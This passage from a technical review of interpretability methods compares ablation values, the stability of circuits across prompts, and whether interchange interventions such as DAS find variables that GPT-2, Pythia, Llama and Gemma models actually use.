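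Replacing a birth-year variable with its mean could be spoofing. The mean is itself a birth year, so later layers may compute as if everyone had been born in 1920.

Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has only two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the classifier lost the component's information, we would expect it to give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If we instead copy in the component's value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and its loss is infinite. Ablation is meant to measure the effect of losing information, but resampling also includes the effect of adding misleading information.

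Their remedy is to use the constant that does the least harm. For a variable V and a set of inputs D, they choose the value a* that minimises

g(a) = average over x in D of L(N(x; V ← a), N(x))

where N(x) is the intact network's output and L measures how far the output with V set to a departs from it. No formula gives a* in general, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

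No input-independent replacement gives a smaller gap than a*, because g(a*) is the smallest value of g. Zero ablation has an average loss of g(0), and mean ablation has g(mean), so neither can do better. Resampling draws its value at random without regard to the current input, so its loss is an average of g over the values it draws, which also cannot be lower than g(a*). For a₃ in the example, g(c) is c² + 1. Resampling averages g(1) and g(−1), which are both 2, while the minimum is g(0) = 1.

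The mean is the best constant if the rest of the network responds linearly to the variable and the loss is squared error. Ablating to the mean and ablating to the best constant therefore give the same result for a₃, which the network adds, but different results for a₂, which it squares.

Li and Janson compared the methods on all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task. Their paired altered inputs had the same sentences with random, distinct names:

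| Ablation value | Best constant's loss gap as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with paired altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.59 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.83 |
| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.83 |
| Paired altered input | 88.9% | – |
| Best constant | – | 0.91 |

The methods differ in scale, and the rank correlations show that they also order the components differently. Zero ablation's order is furthest from the one that paired inputs give. Researchers could correct for the difference in scale by adjusting the threshold, but that wouldn't change the order of the components.

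The best constant carries no more information about the input than zero, the mean or a resampled value does, so Li and Janson attribute all of the other methods' excess to spoofing. For the median component, spoofing would then account for two thirds of the gap under mean ablation and almost nine tenths under zero ablation. This seems right for a₂ but strange for a₁, where the excess under zero ablation is 25 and the obvious explanation is that we removed a number that belongs in the sum. Li and Janson have to count a missing constant as spoofing because their definition of deletion covers only information about the input.

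The proof has a useful consequence for the choice of ablation value. If a component's gap exceeds the threshold with the best constant, it also exceeds it with zero, the mean and resampling, as long as the inputs, loss and threshold stay the same. A component that passes this test therefore doesn't owe its pass to the choice among those four. (It may still fail with paired inputs, as a₃ does when each pair differs only in a₂.)

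The consequence is reversed for circuits, which pass if the gap is small when everything else is ablated. The constant that minimises the gap therefore gives the most lenient test. On the indirect object task, the best circuits of 1,000 connections had a gap 62% lower with fitted constants than with means, and 88% lower than with resampling. Li and Janson take this as evidence that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than people had realised. The fitted constants may also produce some of the behaviour themselves, since gradient descent sets them to reduce the gap.

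A better argument for fitted constants comes from the circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. With fitted constants, the best circuit of the same size improved on the hand-made indirect object circuit by 29%. With the other methods, automatically found circuits beat it by 84–85%, with fewer connections. The argument assumes that the researchers found roughly the right components, in which case a good measure should not rate their circuit so far below the best.

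The replacement can also change where a model appears to store facts. To locate them, researchers had blurred the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" by adding random noise. They then restored a few layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Li and Janson repeated this in GPT-2 XL with a fitted constant instead of noise. They restored five attention layers at a time at the prompt's last token:

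| How the subject is removed | Average recovery around layers 15–23 | Highest recovery from any five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.0% | 20.2% |
| Fitted constant | 1.7% | 42.6% |

With a 5% threshold, a researcher who used noise would typically conclude that the middle layers help recall the fact, while one who used the fitted constant would conclude that they don't.

### Whether the best constant is canonical

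Li and Janson call their method "in a certain sense, a canonical choice" because it uniquely answers the question of what the best performance is that the model could have achieved on a subtask without a given component. But the constant depends on the subtask and the measure of performance, and someone has to choose both.

In the three-term example, suppose the network is fixed and a₃ is +1 on three quarters of the inputs. The best constant is then 0.5 under squared error and 1 under absolute error. If we keep only the inputs on which a₃ is +1, the best constant is 1 under either measure, the error is zero, and a₃ no longer passes.

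Measuring performance also requires a reference to compare the output with. Li and Janson use the intact model's own predictions instead of the correct answers. They consider a model that computes a nearly ideal answer and then adds noise that changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. The components that add the noise matter for reproducing the model's predictions, but not for matching its accuracy.

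They acknowledge much of this in a section on limitations, where they say there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure of importance is the correct one. They also point out that fitted constants can't always avoid spoofing. If a component normally carries strong and exact information, every value it could take may point to some particular input, so no constant can represent uncertainty.

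They also worry that a fitted constant may make the network use a part that had played no role in the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. That argument isn't entirely reassuring because, as Bayat Makou notes, researchers have found backup heads in the indirect object circuit itself, which contribute more after someone ablates the main ones.

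Another way to get a less arbitrary baseline is to train the network with dropout, which sets random parts of its internal state to zero during training. Later layers learn to treat a zero as a missing value, so zero ablation becomes a fair test of deletion. Training, rather than the analyst, would then determine which replacement means "no information". But Li and Janson object that retraining a network this way produces a different network. Dropout also encourages many components to duplicate one another's work, which makes it harder to say what any of them does.

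### Two robustness checks from 2026

More recent studies often run their main experiment with one ablation value and then repeat it with another. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used zero ablation and found that circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks are much less specific to a task than circuits made of single neurons. They then repeated the experiment using means over altered inputs, for six tasks and five language models with up to 4 billion parameters.

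Zero and mean ablation gave largely similar results. For each model, the researchers measured how much accuracy every task lost when they ablated its own circuit or another task's, which gave 180 results. The accuracy losses under the two kinds of ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks. For neuron circuits, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on which of two methods they used to find the circuits.

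The ablation value changed the size of the effects. Under zero ablation, ablating a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy on that task by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. Under mean ablation, the difference was 36.1 points. For Llama-3.2-3B, the difference rose from 19.9 points under zero ablation to 32.2 under mean ablation. The conclusion that neuron circuits are specific to their tasks holds either way, but a claim about how specific they are would need to state the ablation value.

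This check is reassuring about how much damage ablating a given circuit does, but less so about which components belong in the circuit. Li and Subramani found their circuits once and then ablated them in two ways. When finding the circuits, they scored each component by taking the difference between its activations on an input and on an altered version of that input, then multiplying it by the output's sensitivity to that activation. A component whose activation is the same on both inputs gets a score of zero. Components like a₁, for which zero and mean ablation differ most, therefore had little chance of getting into a circuit, which may partly explain why the two ablations agreed so closely. Li and Subramani describe resampling and fitted constants as further options but did not repeat the experiments with them.

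The other check concerns a small effect that seems to depend on the ablation value. Bayat Makou and colleagues found it in their circuits for copying common and rare tokens, and it didn't quite fit their view that the circuits all do the same job. When they took the connections shared by all the circuits and added those found only for one frequency band, such as rare tokens, accuracy improved slightly more on that band than on the others. Under resampling, this advantage was statistically significant in all five models (p ≤ 0.028). Under mean ablation it was not significant in any (p ≥ 0.093), and under zero ablation it nearly vanished. They concluded that the advantage looks like a product of resampling, not a sign of specialised computation.

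The sizes of the advantage, in percentage points of accuracy, don't support this so clearly:

| Model (parameters) | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 1.6 | 6.8 | −0.1 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2.3 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

In the three largest models, the advantage is larger under mean ablation than under resampling but is not statistically significant, possibly because the results are noisier. The shared connections alone reached at most 0.5% accuracy under mean ablation in those models, so the two columns have very different baselines. Zero ablation is even less informative because the complete circuits got less than 0.4% of answers right, which left almost no room for an advantage on any band.

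In a second task, the model has to match a verb to its subject. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that one model had a significant advantage under resampling but no significant advantage under the other two methods. They caution that this pattern is not evidence that the methods disagree. When they compared the methods directly, no difference survived correction for multiple tests. I would apply the same caution to the copying task. The evidence that token frequency matters depends on the ablation value, but it is not clear that the effect itself does.

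Missing constants are a plausible explanation for the collapse under zero ablation. The team found their circuits by removing any connection that they could resample without much effect on the output. Resampling leaves constants in place, so this procedure can discard a connection whose constant contribution the network depends on. Zero ablation then removes all those contributions at once. The team attribute the collapse to internal states unlike any the network normally has. The two explanations are compatible, because missing constants would produce such states.

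### When a replacement is worse and when it answers another question

When two ablation values disagree about a component's importance, one may measure it badly, or the two may measure different things. The three-term example contains both cases. Zero and mean ablation disagree about a₁ because they measure different things, and both results are correct. Zero ablation tests whether the output depends on a₁ being present, which it does. Mean ablation tests whether the output depends on variation in a₁, which it doesn't, because a₁ never varies.

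The mean and the best constant disagree about a₂ for a different reason. Both ablations remove variation and leave constants unchanged, so both test whether a₂'s variation affects the output. It does not, and mean ablation is the less accurate measurement here because it inserts a value that a₂ never has.

I think resampling and the best constant measure different things. Resampling measures how far the output moves when a variable takes its value from another input, while the best constant measures how much worse the network does without the variable's information. Resampling is closer to what an interchange intervention measures, and it is more useful to someone who plans to change the model's behaviour by editing the variable. It is a bad measurement only if we report its result as the loss from missing information. With paired inputs, resampling measures only the effect of whatever differs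 within the pairs.

Zero ablation does reveal dependence on constants, but it is harder to defend even for that purpose, because a trivial rewriting of the network can change the result. It is often better to add reference inputs on which the constant changes. For example, someone who wants to know what makes GPT-2 output a name could include sentences that call for a verb or a number. Ablating with the mean, a resampled value or a fitted constant would then also remove the information that a name is needed, without relying on an arbitrary value such as zero.

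If this is right, choosing an ablation value involves two decisions. The researcher decides what to hold fixed, mainly by choosing the reference inputs, and this depends on what she wants to explain. She also decides how to remove the rest without adding anything false, which she can do well or badly. The network's responses help settle the second decision but not the first. A direction that passes only as a₂ does, because its mean is a value it never takes, is an artefact of the replacement. A direction that passes as a₁ does, by recording that the text is in English, may count as a feature for someone studying how the model handles languages and as background for someone studying how it completes English sentences.

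## How the chosen behaviour and inputs change which components pass

Researchers who agree on an ablation value can still disagree about whether a component passes if they study different inputs or measure the behaviour differently. The inputs matter because an intervention has no effect unless it changes the component's value. If a₃ in the three-term network is +1 on every input, mean ablation and resampling both replace it with +1, so it no longer passes under either.

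The behaviour matters because its metric determines which effects count. Suppose a language model is given "The book on the table" and assigns a probability of 15% to "is" and 5% to "are" as the next word. Ablating one component halves these to 7.5% and 2.5%. The component helps the model predict a verb but doesn't affect which one. The difference in probability drops from 10 points to 5, so the component can pass on that metric. It fails on the logit difference, which depends only on the ratio of the probabilities, because that ratio is still 3 to 1. Of the three studies below that examine this task, subject-verb agreement, one uses the difference in probability and another uses the logit difference.

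### Two groups of sentences with almost separate circuits

Researchers usually compare circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no shared connections score 0. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 score 50/150, or 0.33.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) built 1,000 agreement prompts from various sentence templates and found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each one separately. The prompts fell into two groups by template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no connections between groups. Circuits also varied with the template in Pythia-160M, on the indirect object task, and on a task where the model must name a later year.

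The templates suggest a possible reason for the two groups. Each prompt is paired with a version in which one noun switches between singular and plural, such as "The book from the tables" and "The books from the tables", or "The books that the girl" and "The books that the girls". To choose a verb after "tables", the network has to carry the number of "book" forward from an earlier word. After "girl" it doesn't, because the noun that determines the verb is the last word. The changed noun comes last in six of the fifteen kinds of template and earlier in the other nine. If this explains the split, later layers may read grammatical number from the same direction in both cases, and the circuits would differ even though the feature was the same.

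Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic, doubting that anyone can find a complete circuit for such a task, because there is no limit to the number of templates. A person can handle all these sentences with one rule, so they think the model must have learned redundant algorithms. In one case, they patched a circuit from one prompt into a run on another. The circuit should have encouraged plural verbs, but the model favoured singular ones. They also tried models trained to have few nonzero weights, hoping these would merge the circuits for different templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as sparsity increased, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks.

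One proposal is to define a task as the set of inputs that engage the same circuit. The boundaries between tasks would then depend on the network rather than on how people classify sentences. But the overlap between two circuits depends on their size. If we keep every connection, all prompts have the same circuit and there is only one task. Researchers would still have to decide how large a circuit should be and how much two circuits must overlap to count as the same.

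### Resampled and rephrased prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that rephrasing the prompts did much less harm. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, changed the data, and searched again. One of their changes was a bootstrap, which draws a new sample from the original prompts with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Averaged over models and tasks, the results were:

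| What changed between searches | Overlap of the circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same general kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Both findings can be true because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues averaged each connection's score over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit. Suppose half the prompts depend only on connection x and the other half only on connection y, each with a score of 10. The circuits for two prompts from different halves don't overlap. But if we average over the dataset, x and y both score 5, and every dataset with the same mixture gives the circuit {x, y}. The overlap between datasets is then 1, the maximum, even though no single prompt uses both connections.

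The teams also used different formulas to score connections and, for agreement, different metrics. Both used gradients to estimate each connection's effect, because testing them all by intervention would take a separate run for each. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, because the sentences were too simple. Their paraphrasing average therefore leaves out the task on which Wu's team found the two groups, and it isn't strictly comparable with the other rows.

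The bootstrap changed the circuits more than new datasets did, which is odd because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size from the same source. Something else probably differed too, such as the size or variety of the datasets. Many of the circuits also described the model poorly. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the circuits for indirect object identification had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. With so few connections, small changes have a large effect on overlap. For example, two circuits of six connections that share five have an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71.

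In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured effects exactly by intervening on every connection for every prompt. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. Under the gradient estimate, it often exceeded the mean. So the importance of a connection does vary from prompt to prompt, but the estimate exaggerates the variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts should reduce the error to about 5% of the mean. An error of that size is enough to change the circuit only where many connections score close to the cutoff.

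### Different circuits that do the same job

Low overlap doesn't show that the network works differently on different inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with their copying task. The model reads five tokens, a target and ten distractors, then the same five tokens again, and has to produce the target. The rule never changes, but all the tokens in a prompt come from one of four bands, from rare to common. The team searched three times per band, with new prompts each time:

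| Pythia model (parameters) | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 |

The band makes a statistically reliable difference, but it is tiny compared with the difference between two searches on the same kind of prompt. The differences between searches hardly affected performance. On prompts from another search in the same band, a circuit was 99% to 102% as accurate as on its own prompts. Even the connections found for only one band raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.

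In the largest model, circuits transferred better from rarer tokens to more common ones (92.1% accuracy) than in the other direction (71.7%). The circuits for rarer tokens were larger and contained more of the other circuits' connections, which may explain the gap. Tests of transfer also have to remove everything outside the circuit. Many studies instead keep all the outgoing connections of any component with at least one connection in the circuit. This method raised the score of the connections shared by all the circuits by 22 to 85 percentage points.

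The team also copied the network's internal state at the last token from one prompt into a run on another. In every model above 70 million parameters, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, with almost no difference between swaps within a band and swaps across bands. But the swaps worked best in late layers, where the state probably already contains the answer. They therefore show only that the network stores answers in the same form for rare and common tokens, and it could still compute them in different ways.

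A control experiment shows that the transfer test can detect different mechanisms. The team trained small transformers on a task with two rules, chosen by a cue at the start of the prompt. Under one rule, the network had to copy a token from the prompt, and under the other, it had to use a table memorised in training. In six networks, ablating attention heads impaired copying and ablating MLP blocks impaired use of the table, so the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 57.7% when the team ran a circuit on the other rule's prompts.

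The two groups that Wu's team found look more like the two rules than like the frequency bands, because overlap was high within each group and close to zero between them. It is reasonable to guess that the agreement templates use different mechanisms, but confirming this would take a systematic transfer test between the groups. Bayat Makou and colleagues found nearly complete transfer for subject-verb agreement, but they varied only how common the nouns were, not the sentence structure, so their result doesn't show whether different templates share a mechanism.

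### The prompts on the other side of the comparison

Which components pass depends as much on the inputs used for comparison as on the inputs under study. Méloux and colleagues made altered prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words the network reads. The original prompts stayed the same, but different connections became important as the noise increased, so a small disturbance can travel through different parts of the network than a large one.

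In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) show a similar dependence for circuits made of directions instead of whole components. They take directions from sparse autoencoders at several layers of Gemma-2-2B and link two of them if both are active on the same prompt and point in similar directions. They keep a link if it is clearly more common on prompts that show a behaviour than on a set of contrast prompts. They then average the circuit's directions at each layer to get a steering vector, which they add to the activations to weaken the behaviour. They don't use ablation to choose the links, so the steering is the only causal test.

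They tried this for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever view the user expresses. They then changed the contrast prompts and compared the results with the original circuit and vectors. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

| Contrast prompts | Toxicity: overlap of links | Toxicity: cosine of vectors | Sycophancy: overlap of links | Sycophancy: cosine of vectors |
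|---|---|---|---|---|
| New draw from the same kind of text | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| WikiText | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| OpenWebText | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

For toxicity, switching to general web text replaced almost all the links, but the vectors still reduced the average toxicity score by 0.12, compared with 0.17 originally. The vectors' cosine of 0.60 is an angle of about 53 degrees, so they are related but far from identical. Losing the original links may not matter to someone who wants to reduce toxicity, but someone who wants to list the directions that carry it would get two very different lists.

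For sycophancy, the method found nothing useful with either kind of unrelated text. The sycophancy prompts are multiple-choice questions, so links that deal with that format distinguish them from ordinary prose just as well as links that deal with agreeing. Even with a new draw of similar contrast prompts, the reduction in sycophancy fell from 0.07 to 0.01. The circuit also changed when Saadatinia and colleagues redrew both sets at random. Its overlap with the original was 0.43 for toxicity and 0.22 for sycophancy, although the vectors still worked for both behaviours.

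### Necessary for a task but not specific to it

Li and Subramani checked whether a component that is necessary for a task can justifiably be named after it, for example as an "addition component". They tested six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five language models. For each prompt, they scored all the attention heads and MLP blocks and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its prompts. They then compared ablating the circuit with ablating a random set that had the same number of heads and MLP blocks.

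On this test the components were necessary for most of the tasks. The clear exception was Boolean logic, where ablating the circuit did little more harm than ablating the random set. The circuits were also consistent, covering 88.6% of the median prompt's own top components. But they were not specific to their tasks, since ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. The difference was 5.4 points with a second way of scoring the components.

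Circuits for different tasks mostly contain the same components, with an average overlap of 0.56 between two tasks. Circuits for the same task under the two scoring methods had an overlap of only 0.23, so the scoring method changed the circuit more than the task did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Components that belonged to only one of two circuits were rarely specific to that circuit's task. The exception was addition, where ablating these components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

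Other tasks also need such a component, so calling it a feature of addition would be misleading. But a feature needn't be specific to one task. A model might use a birth-year variable both to estimate ages and to put people in historical order. If several tasks use a variable, that is a reason not to name it after one of them, but it doesn't show that the network has no such variable. An MLP block can also contain many features, so two tasks that need the same block may use different directions in it.

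Circuits made of single neurons are much more specific to their tasks but less consistent across prompts. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half the prompts made up only about 4% of the median prompt's circuit. Li and Subramani also tried directions from sparse autoencoders in Gemma-2-2B, which are closer to what most researchers mean by features. These were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. A set of features that describes a few addition prompts well may therefore be a poor description of addition as a whole.

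### A guarantee against small changes to the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a partial remedy for circuits that change with the sample. They take any method for finding circuits and run it on 1,000 random subsets of the prompts or images. For image networks they usually delete each example with probability p = 0.6 and set a threshold of t = 0.95. A component is certified as part of the circuit if it appears in more than 95% of the runs, and certified as outside it if it is missing from more than 95%. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out. The verdicts come with a guarantee against up to r additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset, where

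r = log(1.5 − t) / log p, rounded down

With the usual settings this is log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change.

Replacing one photograph makes no difference in the 60% of runs where the method deletes that photograph, so it can change a component's share of the runs by at most 40 percentage points. A component that appeared in more than 95% of runs will still appear in more than 55%. This supports a slightly weaker guarantee than the unchanged verdict Anani and colleagues state. The component stays in the circuit in most runs, but its share could fall below 95%, and the method would then abstain.

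Leaving out the unstable components did not hurt performance. On the indirect object task, certified circuits in GPT-2 small reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the connections, while the ordinary method needed 30%. On the task with years, they needed 1% instead of 4%. So at least some of the connections in ordinary circuits seem to be included only because of the particular examples used to find them.

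The guarantee covers only small changes. Larger datasets allow up to 59 changes, but the formula then requires each run to delete more than 98% of the examples. The guarantee doesn't cover moving to a new template, because that changes every prompt. A certified circuit can also combine two mechanisms. If half the prompts depend on connection x and half on connection y, nearly every random subset contains both kinds, so both connections are certified even though no prompt uses both. The analyst still chooses the dataset, the method for finding circuits, the metric and the ablation value.

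### Telling the sources of instability apart

Two searches may give different circuits because of sampling noise, because the model uses different mechanisms for different inputs, or because one mechanism has several adequate descriptions. Researchers can test for each of these explanations, and which one holds affects whether a component is a feature.

If the cause is sampling noise, circuits from separate samples of the same kind of prompt should become more alike as the samples grow. Estimating each connection's effect more accurately can also make them more alike. The standard gradient method moves gradually from the altered input to the original one, then multiplies the total change in an activation by the output's average sensitivity to it. If the activation rises by 4 in the first half of the path, where the sensitivity is 2, and doesn't change in the second half, where the sensitivity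 is 0, its contribution is 4 × 2 = 8, but the standard method gives 4 × 1 = 4. Wu and colleagues multiply the change at each step by the sensitivity at that step, which gives 8. With their method, circuits from separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as with the standard method, and often more.

If the circuits still differ with large samples and good estimates, the next step is to run each circuit on the other's inputs with everything else ablated. If the network uses different mechanisms, at least one circuit should fail, as in the control experiment with two rules. The circuits should be of similar size, since a large one may succeed because it contains both mechanisms. Ideally, a separate ablation would also show that damaging one mechanism leaves the other working.

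If both circuits work on both sets of inputs, they are probably different descriptions of one mechanism. The frequency bands fit this pattern, and the toxicity circuits that shared few links but gave vectors with similar effects fit it more loosely. Noise may still determine which description a search finds. The circuits could instead be separate backup routes, but then the behaviour should survive when researchers remove one of them. In the copying task, removing any one of the 75 circuits left the model with less than 0.5% accuracy. Most of the connections those circuits share are therefore probably part of how the model copies. The evidence is much weaker for a connection that appears in one circuit but not in the next, even though it passed the causal test in the search that found it.

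## Whether a variable that passes is one the network uses

Even if a researcher states every choice behind her test, from the prompts to the pass threshold, a passing score only shows what happens when she changes the variable. It doesn't guarantee that the network computes with that variable when nobody intervenes.

### How a swap can connect unrelated directions

Suppose a layer's state consists of two numbers. The first is −1 if the sentence's subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine, and nothing later in the network uses it. The second determines whether the verb is singular (negative) or plural (positive). "The man next to the counter" produces (−1, −0.5), "The woman next to the counter" produces (1, −0.5), and the network continues both with "is".

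Now take an absurd hypothesis, that the network gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones. The base is the sentence about the man and the source is the sentence about the woman, so the hypothesis predicts "are" after the swap. The result depends on which direction we swap:

| Direction swapped | State after the swap | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Gender only | (1, −0.5) | is |
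| Verb number only | (−1, −0.5) | is |
| The 45-degree line between them | (0, 0.5) | are |

A swap measures how far the source lies from the base along a direction, then moves the base that far in the same direction. On the 45-degree line the distance is √2, and all of it comes from gender. Moving the base that far adds 1 to both numbers, which makes the verb plural. The opposite swap, from the man into the woman, gives (0, −1.5) and "is". Both results match the prediction, even though gender has no effect on the verb anywhere in this network.

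The network's ordinary outputs are enough to refute this hypothesis, since the network produces "is" after "the woman". Hypotheses that correctly predict those outputs are more worrying.

### A dispute over illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this kind of result an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* In their account, the misleading direction combines a disconnected direction, whose value differs between inputs but cannot affect the output, with a dormant one, whose value could affect the output but is normally the same on every input. Because the inputs differ along the disconnected direction, the swap also pushes the state along the dormant one.

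They found an example in GPT-2 small, on the task of working out who receives the drink. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between heads that detect the repeated name and heads that output the other one, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little. Makelov and his co-authors used DAS to look there for a single direction that records whether the repeated name comes first or second. They measured how far each swap reduced the model's logit difference, where 100% would cancel its preference for the right name:

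| What they swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Swaps that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| A DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The team regard the direction they found in the residual stream, the running total of all the layers' outputs, as faithful. But in the MLP block, one direction had a much larger effect than the whole block that contains it. A search for directions can exploit the many dimensions there that are disconnected from the block's output. These make up at least three quarters of the total, because the block computes 3,072 activations but passes on only 768 numbers.

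Makelov and colleagues find another reading implausible, which is that the block contains two directions that carry the name's position and normally cancel out. They doubt it because they expect to find such a direction in nearly every MLP block between two components that exchange information. They also think the same mechanism explains why researchers can edit a fact into layers that don't seem to store it.

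Several of the people who developed DAS disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as discoveries about how networks spread information across neurons. A network's states vary along whatever directions its earlier layers use, and there is no reason to expect later layers to use every part of those directions. A faithful variable can therefore have a disconnected part, and removing that part can weaken a real effect.

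They argue from a toy network that Makelov's team had built. For an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit plainly carries the signal, while an equal mixture of the first two is supposed to be the illusion. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping either direction gives the output 5. The results differ once we remove the disconnected part:

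| Direction | Full swap | Disconnected part removed | Removed, then rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Equal mixture of the first two | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Wu and colleagues report the 1.8 and conclude that the check rejects an obviously faithful direction. However, they left the shortened direction at less than length 1, which also shrinks the swap. They expected rescaling it to length 1 to increase the discrepancy, but doing so removes the discrepancy. The supposed illusion then passes as well, and neither version of the check distinguishes the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded in a footnote that the labels are artificial here, because rotating the hidden units makes the directions exchange roles. In GPT-2, a comparable rotation would have to mix the MLP block's activations with the residual stream.

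The two teams agree much more closely about the numbers from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and obtained an IIA of 4% in the MLP block and 70% in the residual stream. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. They also point out that an intervention can greatly reduce the logit difference without changing the model's answer. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 reduces the logit difference by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit measure because several components often contribute to the same task, and three with an effect of this size would together be enough to change the answer.

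The reply is persuasive on this point, because a researcher who relied on IIA would have rejected the direction in the MLP block. It also criticises a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov's team fitted a direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Any network can appear to follow the algorithm "give the source's answer" in such a test. Wu and colleagues say researchers should fit DAS on many examples and test it on others, as with any trained model.

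### Natural and unnatural states

In the two-number network, the state (0, 0.5) never occurs naturally, because every subject has a gender of −1 or 1. Satchel Grant and three colleagues ask in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* how common such states are and when they matter.

Some unnatural states are almost unavoidable. Suppose a layer's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The team prove that exhaustive swapping produces unnatural states for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured three common methods, including a version of DAS and sparse autoencoders, and found that the edited states differed from natural states more than natural states differ from one another.

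An unnatural state is harmless if the rest of the network responds to it as it would to a natural one. It is harmful if it activates a normally inactive pathway and so produces the predicted output for the wrong reason. It can also change the network's behaviour in ways the test doesn't measure. Grant and his co-authors stress that the harm depends on the claim. Moving gender from −1 to 0 in the two-number network is harmless to any claim about verbs. Moving the verb number from −0.5 to 0.5 is harmless if we claim only that this edit makes the verb plural, but fatal if we claim that the network uses gender to choose the verb.

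The researchers penalise unnatural states while training the alignment map, a remedy they call an initial step. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty brought the edited states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. On synthetic tasks, a version of the penalty that applied only to the causally relevant directions improved the results of swaps on unfamiliar inputs.

A swap can also mislead without producing an unnatural state. Let g be the gender and n the verb number in the two-number network, and suppose we describe the state by g and k = n − g/2, which loses no information. The sentence about the man has g = −1 and k = 0. If we copy g = 1 from the sentence about the woman and keep k = 0, then n = k + g/2 = 0.5, so the new state is (g, n) = (1, 0.5). If plural subjects normally give a verb number of 0.5, this is the state for "The women next to the counter". The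 absurd hypothesis still passes, even though the network has often been in this state.

### Parasite features

The description by g and k is a linear alignment map but not a rotation. *Parasite Features*, by Denis Sutter and co-authors, shows that maps of this kind find spurious variables in trained language models. The paper distinguishes a feature's input side, which determines its value for each input, from its output side, which determines what that value does. A causal test can join the input side of one variable to the output side of another.

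A parasite feature is a variable joining two directions that are unrelated in the network's own computation. Its input side comes from a discriminative direction, along which two classes of input form separate clusters. Its output side comes from a steering direction, along which a large enough push produces one output, and a push the opposite way produces another. Makelov's illusions are a special case. More generally, a parasite feature's discriminative direction may carry information that the network uses for something else, and its steering direction may be active in normal use.

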